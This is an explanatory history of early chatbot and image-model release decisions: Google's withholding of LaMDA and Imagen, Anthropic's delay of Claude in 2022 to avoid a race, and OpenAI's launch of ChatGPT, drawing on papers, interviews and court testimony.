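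Noam Shazeer then joined the team. He had helped invent the Transformer, the type of model behind GPT-2, LaMDA and ChatGPT. He and De Freitas pressed Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot and tried to get it built into Google Assistant. Later they asked for a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with having LaMDA answer users' questions, but executives did not approve a public version. Executives told the pair at least once that the chatbot fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness.

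Executives understandably would not put an experimental chatbot into Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Their refusal to give outside researchers access is harder to explain. Google could have limited who used the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and outside researchers might have found some of the rare failures that the company's own testers missed.

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the dangers of programs like LaMDA and then complaining to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In May 2021, a week before Pichai showed LaMDA on stage, the company promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. People at Google were already arguing about the dangers of language models two years before ChatGPT, so executives did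 not invent the concern afterwards to explain why they were late. It is less clear how much weight those executives gave to the researchers who raised it.

Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which in 2022 launched chatbots that imitated figures such as Socrates. The LaMDA paper, published after they left, notes that both men did the work while at Google. Shazeer later said, "we decided we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". He returned to Google and helped lead its Gemini models, but by July 2026 he had left again, this time for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

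Google's spokesman replied that the pair's work had been interesting, but that a research prototype was far from a product people could safely use every day. He said the chatbot had gone through many reviews, and that Google had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years".

### The AI Test Kitchen

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022 but decided against it when his conclusion that the model was sentient started to cause controversy inside the company. Google fired him that year after he published his conversations with LaMDA. It said that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its employment and data-security policies.

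Google instead built an app, the AI Test Kitchen, and in August 2022 began admitting small groups of people who had signed up. They could ask LaMDA to describe an imaginary place, break a goal into smaller steps, or chat about dogs. Google therefore limited what people could talk to LaMDA about, as well as how many could use it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT three months later, people could ask it about anything, although it refused some requests.

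A few professional writers also used a Google writing tool that ran on LaMDA. In a story carried by Fortune (2023), one of them, the novelist Robin Sloan, said he believed Google was being "thoughtful and cautious". The story also mentioned clichés and some gender bias in the model's writing.

### The reasons people have given

Some Google employees who worried about Meena had Microsoft's chatbot Tay in mind, according to Fox Business. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in 2016 and had to withdraw it after users goaded it into posting offensive messages, including support for Hitler. Microsoft was mocked, and executives elsewhere saw that an experiment could seriously damage a company's reputation. Thoppilan and colleagues later tested LaMDA for similar failures by having people try to provoke it.

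People who worked at Google, or spoke for it, have given several other reasons for withholding the chatbot.

| Reported reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| Safety and bias | Google, when it announced Meena; Gaurav Nemade, on why leaders refused a release |
| Ethical concerns above all | Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer |
| Wrong answers | Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, to staff in December 2022 |
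| Damage to Google's reputation | Dean and Pichai, to staff in December 2022; unnamed current and former employees |
| Danger to search advertising | Unnamed current and former employees |
| Controversy over Lemoine's claims | Lemoine |

Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company earned in 2022. Employees told the reporters that executives feared a bad public demo could hurt that business. A good chatbot might also have threatened it, because Google sells advertising next to lists of links, and some people in the industry thought a program that answered questions directly could replace those lists. Executives also worried about upsetting website owners, who depend on Google for visitors.

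Nobody at Google seems to have cited advertising on the record as a reason for withholding LaMDA. This doesn't tell us much, since a company would rather talk about safety than about protecting its profits. Turc and Nemade had less reason to flatter Google after they left, and both put ethics or safety first among its reasons. But engineers and product managers usually hear only the reasons executives choose to give.

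The reasons for delay also overlap. Suppose LaMDA had told someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The person might have been hurt, newspapers would have reported the chatbot's advice, and some readers would have trusted Google's search results less. An executive who cared about only one of these outcomes would still have had a reason to delay.

Dean's comments show how hard it is to separate Google's reasons for caution. In December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, employees at a company-wide meeting asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had similar technology. Dean told them that a chatbot "really strikes a need that people seem to have", 9to5Google (2022) reported. But he said Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up if it gave people wrong information, and so was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according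 to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, which reproduced part of a CNBC report. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that Pichai also warned staff that moving too quickly could harm Google's reputation.

Dean and Pichai were explaining to worried employees why a much smaller company had overtaken Google, and describing the delay as a choice would have been comforting. Still, they were surprisingly open about the company's self-interest. Google had publicly cited safety and bias in 2020, but with staff they also talked about its reputation. Other executives kept to the public explanation. According to *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022), James Manyika, who oversaw technology and society at Google, told a conference that month that AI came with "an extraordinary range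 of risks and challenges".

Later accounts agree that Google had the technology early. In October 2023, Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google Search, appears to have testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that the company "were keeping it behind the covers" while gradually developing it. "It" seems to mean generative AI. Fortune (2023) noted that his testimony clashed with the confidence about AI that Google showed investors. Google had an interest in seeming vulnerable to competition at the trial and strong on an earnings call.

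Mustafa Suleyman later went further and called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to Kelly, a journalist at the technology site ITPro. Thoppilan and colleagues had thanked Suleyman for his help with LaMDA, so he knew the project well. But he was running Microsoft's AI business when he made the remark, and people who worked on an unreleased product tend to remember it fondly. His comparison fairly describes what LaMDA was for, but it doesn't show that the public would have liked LaMDA as much as it liked ChatGPT, because Google never tested this.

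### Imagen

Google announced Imagen in May 2022, a month after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2. The researchers explained in the paper why they were withholding the model.

Imagen is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. It learns to do this from real pictures with noise added. A separate language model turns the user's description into numbers that guide each step. Imagen first produces a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and two further models enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024.

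In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported that Imagen's language model mattered more than they had expected. They used T5, which Google had trained on text alone and had already published, without adjusting it for images. Using a bigger version of T5 improved the results much more than enlarging the part of Imagen that generates the image.

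Google's researchers compared Imagen with DALL·E 2 on a standard collection of captioned photographs. They used a measure called FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. Imagen scored 7.27 and DALL·E 2 scored 10.39, and lower is better. Because FID does not always match what people see, the researchers also wrote 200 test prompts with unusual combinations of objects, misspellings, words to display in the picture and other difficulties. Human judges who saw eight pictures from each model for each prompt preferred Imagen both for realism and for how well the pictures matched the prompt.

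Google's researchers chose the prompts and ran the comparison, so an outside test would have been more convincing. But OpenAI's researchers let them use pictures from DALL·E 2, and Saharia and colleagues say they did not hand-pick Imagen's pictures. At least on these tests, Google had the better model a month after OpenAI announced DALL·E 2.

Imagen was worse at generating images of people than of other subjects. Judges saw a photograph and an image Imagen had generated from the same caption, and chose which looked more real. They picked Imagen's image about 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart. That rose to about 44% when the researchers left out captions that mentioned people.

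Saharia and colleagues gave two main reasons for not releasing Imagen's code or a public demo. People could misuse the model to harass others or spread misinformation, and it might produce biased images even for users with no bad intentions. In their own small tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and often matched the gender of people in different professions to Western stereotypes.

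They traced part of this problem to the training data. Google had used about 460 million captioned pictures from its own collections and about 400 million from LAION-400M, a public dataset collected from the web by a German non-profit. Google filtered some of this data to remove pornography and abusive language. But outside researchers had audited LAION-400M and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Saharia and colleagues wrote that this finding informed their judgement that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time".

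With GPT-2, OpenAI had worried mainly about deliberate misuse. A company can try to keep out spammers and propagandists by checking who its users are, as OpenAI was doing with the waiting list for DALL·E 2. Checking users does not stop the model from giving an ordinary user a racist picture. To prevent that, Google would have had to clean the data and retrain the model, or filter its output.

Google trained Imagen on data that it would not trust in a public product. Saharia and colleagues justified this by saying that they were doing research, and that applications for users were largely out of scope. They restricted Imagen's release but did not propose restricting its development, and they encouraged others to explore even larger language models for generating images. They also promised to look for a way to let outsiders audit their models without opening them to everyone.

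### Stable Diffusion, and what rivals could copy

Unlike Google, the start-up Stability AI released its image model, Stable Diffusion, to the public in August 2022, first as a hosted service. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, and the company officially published them on 22 August, three months after Google announced Imagen. Anyone with a good graphics card could then make pictures at home and switch off the filter meant to block offensive ones.

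Stable Diffusion came from a separate line of research from Imagen. It used latent diffusion, which saves a great deal of computing by working on a compressed version of the picture. Researchers at LMU Munich and their collaborators had published that method in December 2021, five months before the Imagen paper. Saharia and colleagues had included an earlier latent diffusion model in their comparison, and their judges preferred Imagen. The public would therefore have got a capable image model even if Google had said nothing about Imagen.

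Google had treated pictures collected by LAION, a German non-profit, as a reason to withhold Imagen. Stability AI used pictures from a larger LAION collection to train Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download.

Rivals borrowed some of Google's methods. Stable Diffusion's developers wrote in its documentation that, like Imagen, it used a language component whose weights they had left unchanged. In April 2023 a research group at Stability AI published IF, a model that followed Imagen much more closely. It used T5 to process the description, generated an image of 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it in two steps.

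The Imagen paper made this sort of imitation easier by saving other groups many experiments. A developer who read it would know to use a larger language model before enlarging the image generator, and could download T5, the language model Imagen used, for free. The paper also gave the size of each component, the number of chips and training steps, and several techniques that Google had found essential. About half of the training images were public. A rival still had to write the code, find more images and pay for the computing, so only a well-funded group was likely to get a model as good as Google's.

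The LaMDA paper was useful in the same way. It showed that fewer than 20,000 conversations with crowd workers, which a start-up could easily afford, could make a chatbot safer and more accurate, and it explained how to collect and score them. Google kept the conversations and the trained model private, but a competitor could hire its own crowd workers. Character Technologies had an even better source than the paper, because two of LaMDA's creators had founded the company.

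Withholding the weights therefore protected Google almost completely from blame for what strangers might do with its models. It did much less to protect the public from chatbots and image generators in general, since other developers could follow the published methods and make their own decisions about release. Solaiman describes a tension between reducing a model's risks and concentrating power in the company that holds it. Google kept some of that power by keeping its models private, but gave up part of the advantage by publishing how it had made them.

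Google's researchers had good reasons to publish. Publishing let other scientists check their claims, and many of the researchers had joined the company expecting to do open research. In November 2022, a reporter asked Zoubin Ghahramani, one of Google's research leaders, about the excitement over DALL·E. He said it was "a little bit annoying sometimes" because Google had developed much of the technology, according to MarketBeat (2023). "We're not in this to get the 'likes' and the clicks, right?" he added. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of that month.

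## Keeping a model private to avoid a race: Anthropic's Claude in 2022

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not put it on sale until March 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his main worry about releasing Claude was how other AI companies would respond. Earlier decisions to hold back models had different reasons. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it worried about how other people would use it, and Google worried that its chatbots would give ordinary users offensive or false answers.

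Amodei, OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned with six senior colleagues in late 2020. They founded Anthropic early the next year, and seven more people from OpenAI soon joined them. Several of the founders had worked on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, which describe how a model improves predictably as its developer adds data, computing power and parameters. The scaling laws led them to expect fast progress. They also meant that, as Amodei later said, "anyone can build it if they have enough money," so no company could count on a secret technique to keep its lead.

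### Three accounts of the decision

Anthropic gave the earliest of the three main accounts in two sentences of *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. It said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

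*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 article in TIME, gives a longer account. According to the article, Anthropic had just finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, and the chatbot was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He knew that releasing it could make the company, which then had about 50 staff, rich and famous. He decided to keep testing it internally, partly because he did not want to set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, which would put his decision in late August or early September.

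In February 2026, Amodei said on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had not released an early version of Claude because it might "kick off an arms race" and leave the company too little time to build such systems safely, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026). NDTV quoted the same remarks with slightly different wording.

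| Account | When Anthropic had the model | Why it held Claude back | Why it later released Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Trained in spring 2022 | To use it for safety research | The gap to public models had narrowed |
| Perrigo, 2024 | Had just finished training in summer 2022 | To avoid a race and continue safety testing | No reason given |
| Amodei in The Singju Post, February 2026 | An "early version" in 2022, before ChatGPT | To avoid a race and have time to build safely | Another company had already started the race |

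The dates are fairly easy to reconcile. Anthropic could have finished training Claude on ordinary text in spring and fine-tuned it into an assistant by summer, or Perrigo could be describing a later version. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have explained the difference publicly.

How much the fear of a race explains the delay depends on whether Claude was ready for the public. Using a model for safety research is different from testing whether that model is safe. If Claude still needed testing in August 2022, a careful company would have delayed it even without rivals. If it was ready, the fear of a race must have been the main reason for the delay. Perrigo mentions both the testing and the race, but doesn't report what Anthropic was testing for or whether Claude failed.

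Anthropic's 2023 account already suggests that it withheld Claude partly to avoid a race, although Amodei emphasized the race more in 2026. This makes it less likely that he settled on that explanation only after seeing how the industry reacted to ChatGPT. The narrowing gap between Claude and other companies' models was a reason to release Claude only if Anthropic had been worried about showing the world something new. It would have been irrelevant if Claude's faults were the only concern. The two sentences appear in a passage about capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Anthropic said there that it usually did not publish such work because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrations for the same reason.

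### How a launch could start a race

The argument for withholding Claude has several steps, which Amodei has never set out all in one place. If Anthropic had opened Claude to the public in September 2022, millions of people might have discovered that a computer program could write an essay or answer questions about their work. Investors and managers at other companies would have noticed. Companies that already had a similar chatbot would have come under pressure to release it, and those without one would have hurried to train one. Safety testing would have been an obvious thing to cut, because it takes time and customers don't see it. Anthropic would have been under the same pressure, which is presumably why Amodei spoke of not having enough time to build systems safely.

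Amodei said that Anthropic "could see the power of the models" and that a couple of other companies could too. If so, launching Claude would have taught those companies little about what was technically possible. Google, for example, had been testing LaMDA for more than a year. But a launch could still have shown them that the public wanted a chatbot, and made it harder for their executives to justify waiting. It could also have alerted everyone else, including start-ups and governments, to the models' power.

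Amodei called the situation a "one-time overhang". The public would learn from the first popular chatbot what a few companies already knew about language models. After that, withholding a later model would not make people forget what chatbots could do. He was therefore describing a rare opportunity to delay a race, not a general rule that Anthropic should keep its best model private. NDTV took the phrase to mean that Anthropic temporarily had an edge, which fits less well with Amodei's remark that other companies had seen the same thing.

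Amodei told Perrigo that the decision resembled the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs must each choose whether to wait or rush. If both wait, each gets 3 points, and if both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Rushing therefore earns a lab 4 points instead of 3 if the other waits, and 1 instead of 0 if the other rushes, so both rush. Each gets 1 point, although both would have got 3 by waiting.

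By comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic waited, OpenAI rushed, and Anthropic got the worst result. But people can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma by making an agreement, or by cooperating visibly and hoping the other side does the same. Anthropic did not announce in 2022 that it was holding Claude back, so OpenAI and Google had no public act of restraint to copy. They could have learned about it privately, and OpenAI is rumoured to have hurried because it had heard about Claude. If so, keeping the model quiet did not prevent the pressure Anthropic was worried about.

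Announcing that Anthropic had a chatbot too impressive to release would have advertised what was possible. OpenAI had drawn a great deal of attention to GPT-2 this way. A lab that hides what its model can do to avoid a race will find it hard to persuade other labs to withhold theirs, since it can't easily tell them what it is giving up.

Amodei told Perrigo he suspected that keeping Claude private "was the right thing to do," but said "it's not totally clear-cut." He had good reason for doubt, because the race began anyway. He preferred to change the incentives so that companies no longer lose by being careful, and he hoped Anthropic's later safety policies would do this.

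### Building the model but not selling it

Despite its concern about a race, Anthropic thought it would be a mistake not to build Claude at all. In its 2023 post, it argued that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models, because large models behave differently from small ones and sometimes change suddenly as they grow. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also require a capable model, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps supervise its own training so the developer needs fewer human judgements.

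Anthropic acknowledged that this created a difficult trade-off. Safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying outdated models. Withholding Claude seemed to offer most of the benefit with less risk of speeding up that release. Anthropic's researchers could study a powerful model while the public, and with luck its competitors, saw nothing new.

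Anthropic held back Claude's release but planned to keep training more capable models. Some critics told Perrigo that building such models adds to competitive pressure, whatever Anthropic does with them. Rivals can hear about a private model from departing employees, investors or outside testers, and knowing that a lab is building powerful systems gives them a reason to keep up, even if they have never seen the results.

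Anthropic does not seem to have thought that Claude itself was very dangerous. It was more afraid of where a race might lead than of what people might do with its 2022 chatbot. In his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, submitted to the US Senate in December 2023, co-founder Jared Kaplan wrote that Anthropic did not believe the systems then available posed an imminent concern. By that time, Claude and several competing chatbots were on the market. Kaplan did not discuss the decision to withhold Claude, but his view fits Amodei's explanation.

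### What outsiders could check

All three accounts depend on people at Anthropic. Perrigo spent three days at its headquarters and interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees, which is better than relying on a company statement. But employees who agreed with a decision, and whose company later gained a good reputation for it, are not ideal witnesses to its motives. TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, also runs Salesforce, which had invested in Anthropic. Perrigo disclosed this, and the article includes plenty of criticism of Anthropic.

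Anthropic wrote in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* that it had given selected outside researchers access to Claude since 2022, before Claude was on sale, which is some evidence that the model existed. Those researchers could in principle confirm this and describe how well Claude worked, but Anthropic did not name them there or report what they found. Their access also means that Anthropic never kept Claude entirely to itself, though it withheld the model from customers.

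Anthropic published its paper on Constitutional AI on 15 December 2022, just over two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. It could hardly have planned the experiments, run them and written the paper in that time, and it said the method works only on large models. Anthropic must therefore have had a capable assistant of some kind before ChatGPT. The paper's date doesn't show that this assistant was ready for the public, or why Anthropic had not released it.

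Nobody can tell from the public record how good Claude was in August 2022. Google published LaMDA's scores for safety and groundedness, and OpenAI published GPT-2's results on standard tests before releasing the full model. Anthropic did not announce Claude in 2022 or publish a comparison with other chatbots of the time. Testing the version it sold in March 2023 would not show how good the earlier one was, because Anthropic had months to improve it.

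Perrigo's description of Claude as far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen is also hard to interpret. Amodei had left OpenAI well over a year earlier, so he presumably had no regular access to its unreleased models. The description could be accurate even if OpenAI or Google had a model as good as Claude.

In 2026, Amodei said the decision was "well documented". The public documents consistently show how Anthropic explained it afterwards, but a memo or message from the summer of 2022 would be much better evidence of what its leaders thought before ChatGPT, when they could not have known how people would react to a chatbot. Anthropic could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing one.

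### Claude's release in March 2023

Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, six days after it published its explanation for the delay. Metz (2023) reported in Bloomberg's *Chatbot Claude Latest to Challenge ChatGPT* that the company was offering Claude to businesses to build into their own products, after the search company DuckDuckGo had tested it. The model came in two versions, Claude and the cheaper, faster Claude Instant, and customers could use either through a web page or an API (Willison, 2023, *14th March 2023*). Anthropic still chose who got access, and did not open a version to the general public until it released Claude 2 that July.

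Rappler's *Alphabet-backed Anthropic releases OpenAI competitor Claude* described a product that did much the same work as ChatGPT, such as editing legal contracts and writing computer code. Claude also shared one of ChatGPT's main weaknesses, which was that it could make up facts. Inquirer Technology's *Anthropic AI Launched ChatGPT Rival Claude* reported that Anthropic admitted this and that the AI researcher Dan Elton got Claude to describe a chemical that does not exist. Google's executives gave this problem as a reason for caution, and months of safety work at Anthropic had not fixed it. Anthropic was evidently willing to sell a chatbot with this fault once others were doing so.

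Anthropic said the gap to public models was "smaller", which implied that a gap remained. Some readers concluded that Claude was still slightly better than anything the public could use, and worried that releasing it would push competitors to improve their own models. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic launched Claude, so any lead Anthropic still had over public models on 8 March may have disappeared within a week.

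The race explains why Anthropic might have waited until 30 November 2022, but not why it took another three and a half months to launch. In Amodei's account, Anthropic could release its chatbot once another company had released one. But a launch also requires renting enough computers, setting prices, writing rules for users and finding out how the model behaves with real customers. Anthropic seems to have started letting in a limited number of users in about January, and the trial with DuckDuckGo was probably part of this preparation.

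That affects how much time the decision could have gained. Amodei said that "the world probably gained a few months", which matches the three months between the decision Perrigo describes and ChatGPT's launch. But this assumes that Anthropic could have launched Claude almost immediately. If it had decided in late August to launch, and had taken as long to prepare as it did after ChatGPT, Claude would have come out in about the middle of December, after ChatGPT. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic might have moved faster with a simple demonstration on a web page, but a few months looks like the most the delay could have gained. This estimate doesn't cover whether the overhang made the race faster once it began.

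Amodei also said that waiting was "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo put the likely cost in the billions of dollars. Both are guesses about how the public would have received Claude, and a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve a sudden influx of users. In the same interview, Amodei described Anthropic as an enterprise company, which serves other businesses. He cited the 2022 decision as proof of Anthropic's sincerity after Kamath told him that people distrust companies that claim to be doing good, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Still, even a small chance of success like ChatGPT's would have been worth a lot of money to a start-up, and Anthropic gave up that chance for as long as it waited.

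### Money and the collapse of FTX

When Anthropic published its explanation in March 2023, some readers suspected the company was releasing Claude because it needed money. Its biggest investor had been FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which had put in $500 million. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic began its limited release about two months later. Google invested $300 million in February, according to Spiria's *Claude friendlier than ChatGPT* (2023), and the full launch followed in March.

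This order of events fits the suspicion. Anthropic planned to keep training larger models, which required a great deal of money. Amodei later said that Claude 3, released in 2024, cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. FTX, Anthropic's largest backer, had collapsed, and paying customers would have made it easier to attract new investors. In its March post, the company gave only the narrower gap as its reason for deploying Claude and did not mention revenue.

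But Anthropic kept the $500 million after FTX went bankrupt. FTX had bought a share of Anthropic, and its bankruptcy estate sold most of that share in March 2024. Anthropic lost a source of future funding, which was a less urgent problem than losing money it already had. No public document shows that it was running short of money at the end of 2022.

ChatGPT also appeared so soon after the bankruptcy that the dates don't distinguish between the two explanations. Anthropic had been waiting for someone else to start the race and had lost its main investor, and either would have led it to release its chatbot in early 2023.

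Revenue is a poor explanation for Anthropic's original decision to wait, since a company that cared mainly about revenue would have released Claude in the summer. But its funding may help explain why it was able to wait. Bankman-Fried identified with effective altruism, a movement that took catastrophic risks from AI seriously early on, and Anthropic's other early backers included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who also had ties to the movement. Such investors were probably more willing than most to let a young company hold back its best product.

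## Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and how its rivals responded

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website open to anyone with an account. OpenAI had not used its best model for ChatGPT, and the people who made the chatbot expected only modest interest. Google was still admitting small groups to its AI Test Kitchen, and Anthropic had shown Claude only to selected outsiders. Both companies launched their own chatbots within four months.

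### What ChatGPT added to models already on sale

ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, a family of language models that developers could already pay to use through OpenAI's API. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on making models do what people want, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year and that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that raw ability differed little on standard tests.

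The biggest change was in the fine-tuning, which OpenAI (2022) described in its launch post. People first wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Then people ranked several replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate a reply. Finally, the chatbot generated replies, the reward model scored them, and the training software adjusted the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

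OpenAI had already used the method on InstructGPT, an instruction-following model it released in January 2022. For ChatGPT, it added conversations to the training data. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he died in 1506 and then described what he might have thought.

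The human ratings also produced some of ChatGPT's odd habits. According to Leike, nobody programmed it to begin answers with "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but the raters ranked such replies highly. They also preferred long answers that looked thorough, so ChatGPT often wrote too much.

The chat format let people ask follow-up questions or explain what they meant, whereas earlier models had mostly required a carefully worded prompt. Schulman thought this made ChatGPT more usable. It was also free, and it was the first language model OpenAI had aimed at the general public.

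Any developer could have used GPT-3.5 in the spring of 2022, but most people had never heard of it. The overhang that ChatGPT closed therefore did not come from OpenAI withholding GPT-3.5. OpenAI did withhold GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and did not release until March 2023.

### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI called the launch a "research preview". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the company wanted the public's help finding and fixing the chatbot's flaws. It ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful feedback. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced ChatGPT on Twitter as "an early demo of what's possible".

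Few people at OpenAI seem to have thought ChatGPT would be popular. Willison (2023) quotes The Atlantic's report that some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, with the highest guess being 100,000. Many others, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had launched. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". According to Business Insider, he later wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

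Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, remembered it a little differently. He knew that many general-purpose chatbots had failed, but said a private trial had given the team confidence that people might enjoy this one. But nobody who has described the launch claims to have foreseen its scale, and OpenAI would presumably have rented more computers if it had expected a hit.

Before the launch, OpenAI had employees and outside groups try to make ChatGPT misbehave, and gave trusted users early access. But Heaven reports that the team prepared for this release just as it had for earlier ones, because it had built ChatGPT with the same techniques. Agarwal said the team did not see "a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 also gave the unwanted answers they found. Schulman worried most about ChatGPT's tendency to make things up. He said OpenAI went ahead after limited tests suggested that ChatGPT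 was a bit more factual and safe than other models.

OpenAI had used a similar argument in 2019, when it justified publishing the largest GPT-2 partly on the grounds that it added little to the version already available. Comparing how often two models give bad answers leaves out how many people receive those answers. If a new chatbot makes mistakes half as often as the old model but people use it a hundred times as much, they see fifty times as many mistakes. The audience also changes, since a teenager using ChatGPT for homework might not know that language models invent facts, while a developer paying for GPT-3.5 probably did.

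ChatGPT's known faults would have been a small problem if only 100,000 people had tried it. By underestimating demand, OpenAI also underestimated how much harm they could do. Agarwal later said that ChatGPT's popularity had made problems the team already knew about "bubble up and become critical".

OpenAI's board, which governed the company on behalf of its non-profit parent, had little or no part in the decision to launch ChatGPT. Former director Helen Toner testified that the directors learned about it from social media, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She was testifying in a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accusing the company of abandoning its charitable purpose.

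Shivon Zilis, also a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) links her remark to the preparations for the launch. Her account is hard to reconcile with Toner's testimony, unless she meant that the directors complained afterwards. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. The judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, not this launch.

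Toner and Zilis do agree that management did not consult the board. Perhaps no one thought a free demo of a year-old model needed the directors' approval. But the board was responsible for OpenAI's mission, and it never considered the release that had the largest effect on the rest of the industry.

### Why OpenAI launched it in November

OpenAI had a chatbot well before it decided to launch one. Schulman said testers had been using earlier versions for a few months. According to a February 2023 Forbes report quoted by Willison, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and while Stable Diffusion and similar programs were making AI popular.

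Reuters gave a different reason in a June 2026 report, which CNA published as *Anthropic v. OpenAI*. Four people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

The Atlantic had already reported in November 2023 that OpenAI hurried because of a rumour about Anthropic. Its article drew on interviews with ten current and former OpenAI employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. But Reuters may have spoken to some of the same people, so the two reports don't necessarily confirm each other. Someone "familiar with the matter" could also have heard Altman give the order or only heard about it from a colleague.

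Nobody at OpenAI seems to have publicly denied the rumour. In the published interviews, the four employees who spoke to Heaven talked about feedback and learning from users, and did not mention Anthropic. This is weak evidence against the rumour, because employees promoting a successful product had little reason to say they had rushed it out to beat a company founded by their former colleagues.

The two explanations are compatible. Two weeks is very little time to build and test a chatbot from scratch, but it is enough to revive one that testers have been using for months. The failed alternatives and the excitement over Stable Diffusion could explain why OpenAI was reconsidering its chatbot, and the rumour about Anthropic could explain the sudden deadline. The rumour probably affected the date, but it is harder to say whether OpenAI would have released ChatGPT without it.

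If Altman did hurry because of Anthropic, he was trying to beat a launch that Anthropic had decided against, and his mistaken belief that it was coming put as much pressure on him as a correct one would have.

An email from Altman is better evidence of how he thought about competition, because he wrote it before ChatGPT launched. On 1 October 2022 he told the board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison reproduced the passage after it came out in Musk's lawsuit.

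Weeks before the reported rumour about Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive was already treating the timing of a release as a way to compete. The email concerns a different release, and OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time, but he was proposing to give away a model much stronger than GPT-2, partly to stop competitors from raising money. In 2019, OpenAI had withheld GPT-2's weights partly to limit how many groups had such a model.

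### Galactica

On 15 November 2022, the same month that ChatGPT launched, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model it had trained on scientific papers and reference works. Scientists soon posted examples of fluent nonsense and invented citations, and Meta took the demo down two days later. Fedus recalled Galactica's withdrawal a year later when he explained why he had not expected ChatGPT to attract much attention, Business Insider reports.

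ChatGPT also made things up, but people used it anyway. OpenAI listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" first among the chatbot's limitations. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article in an AI newsletter in the week after the launch, pointed out that ChatGPT shared the weaknesses of earlier language models.

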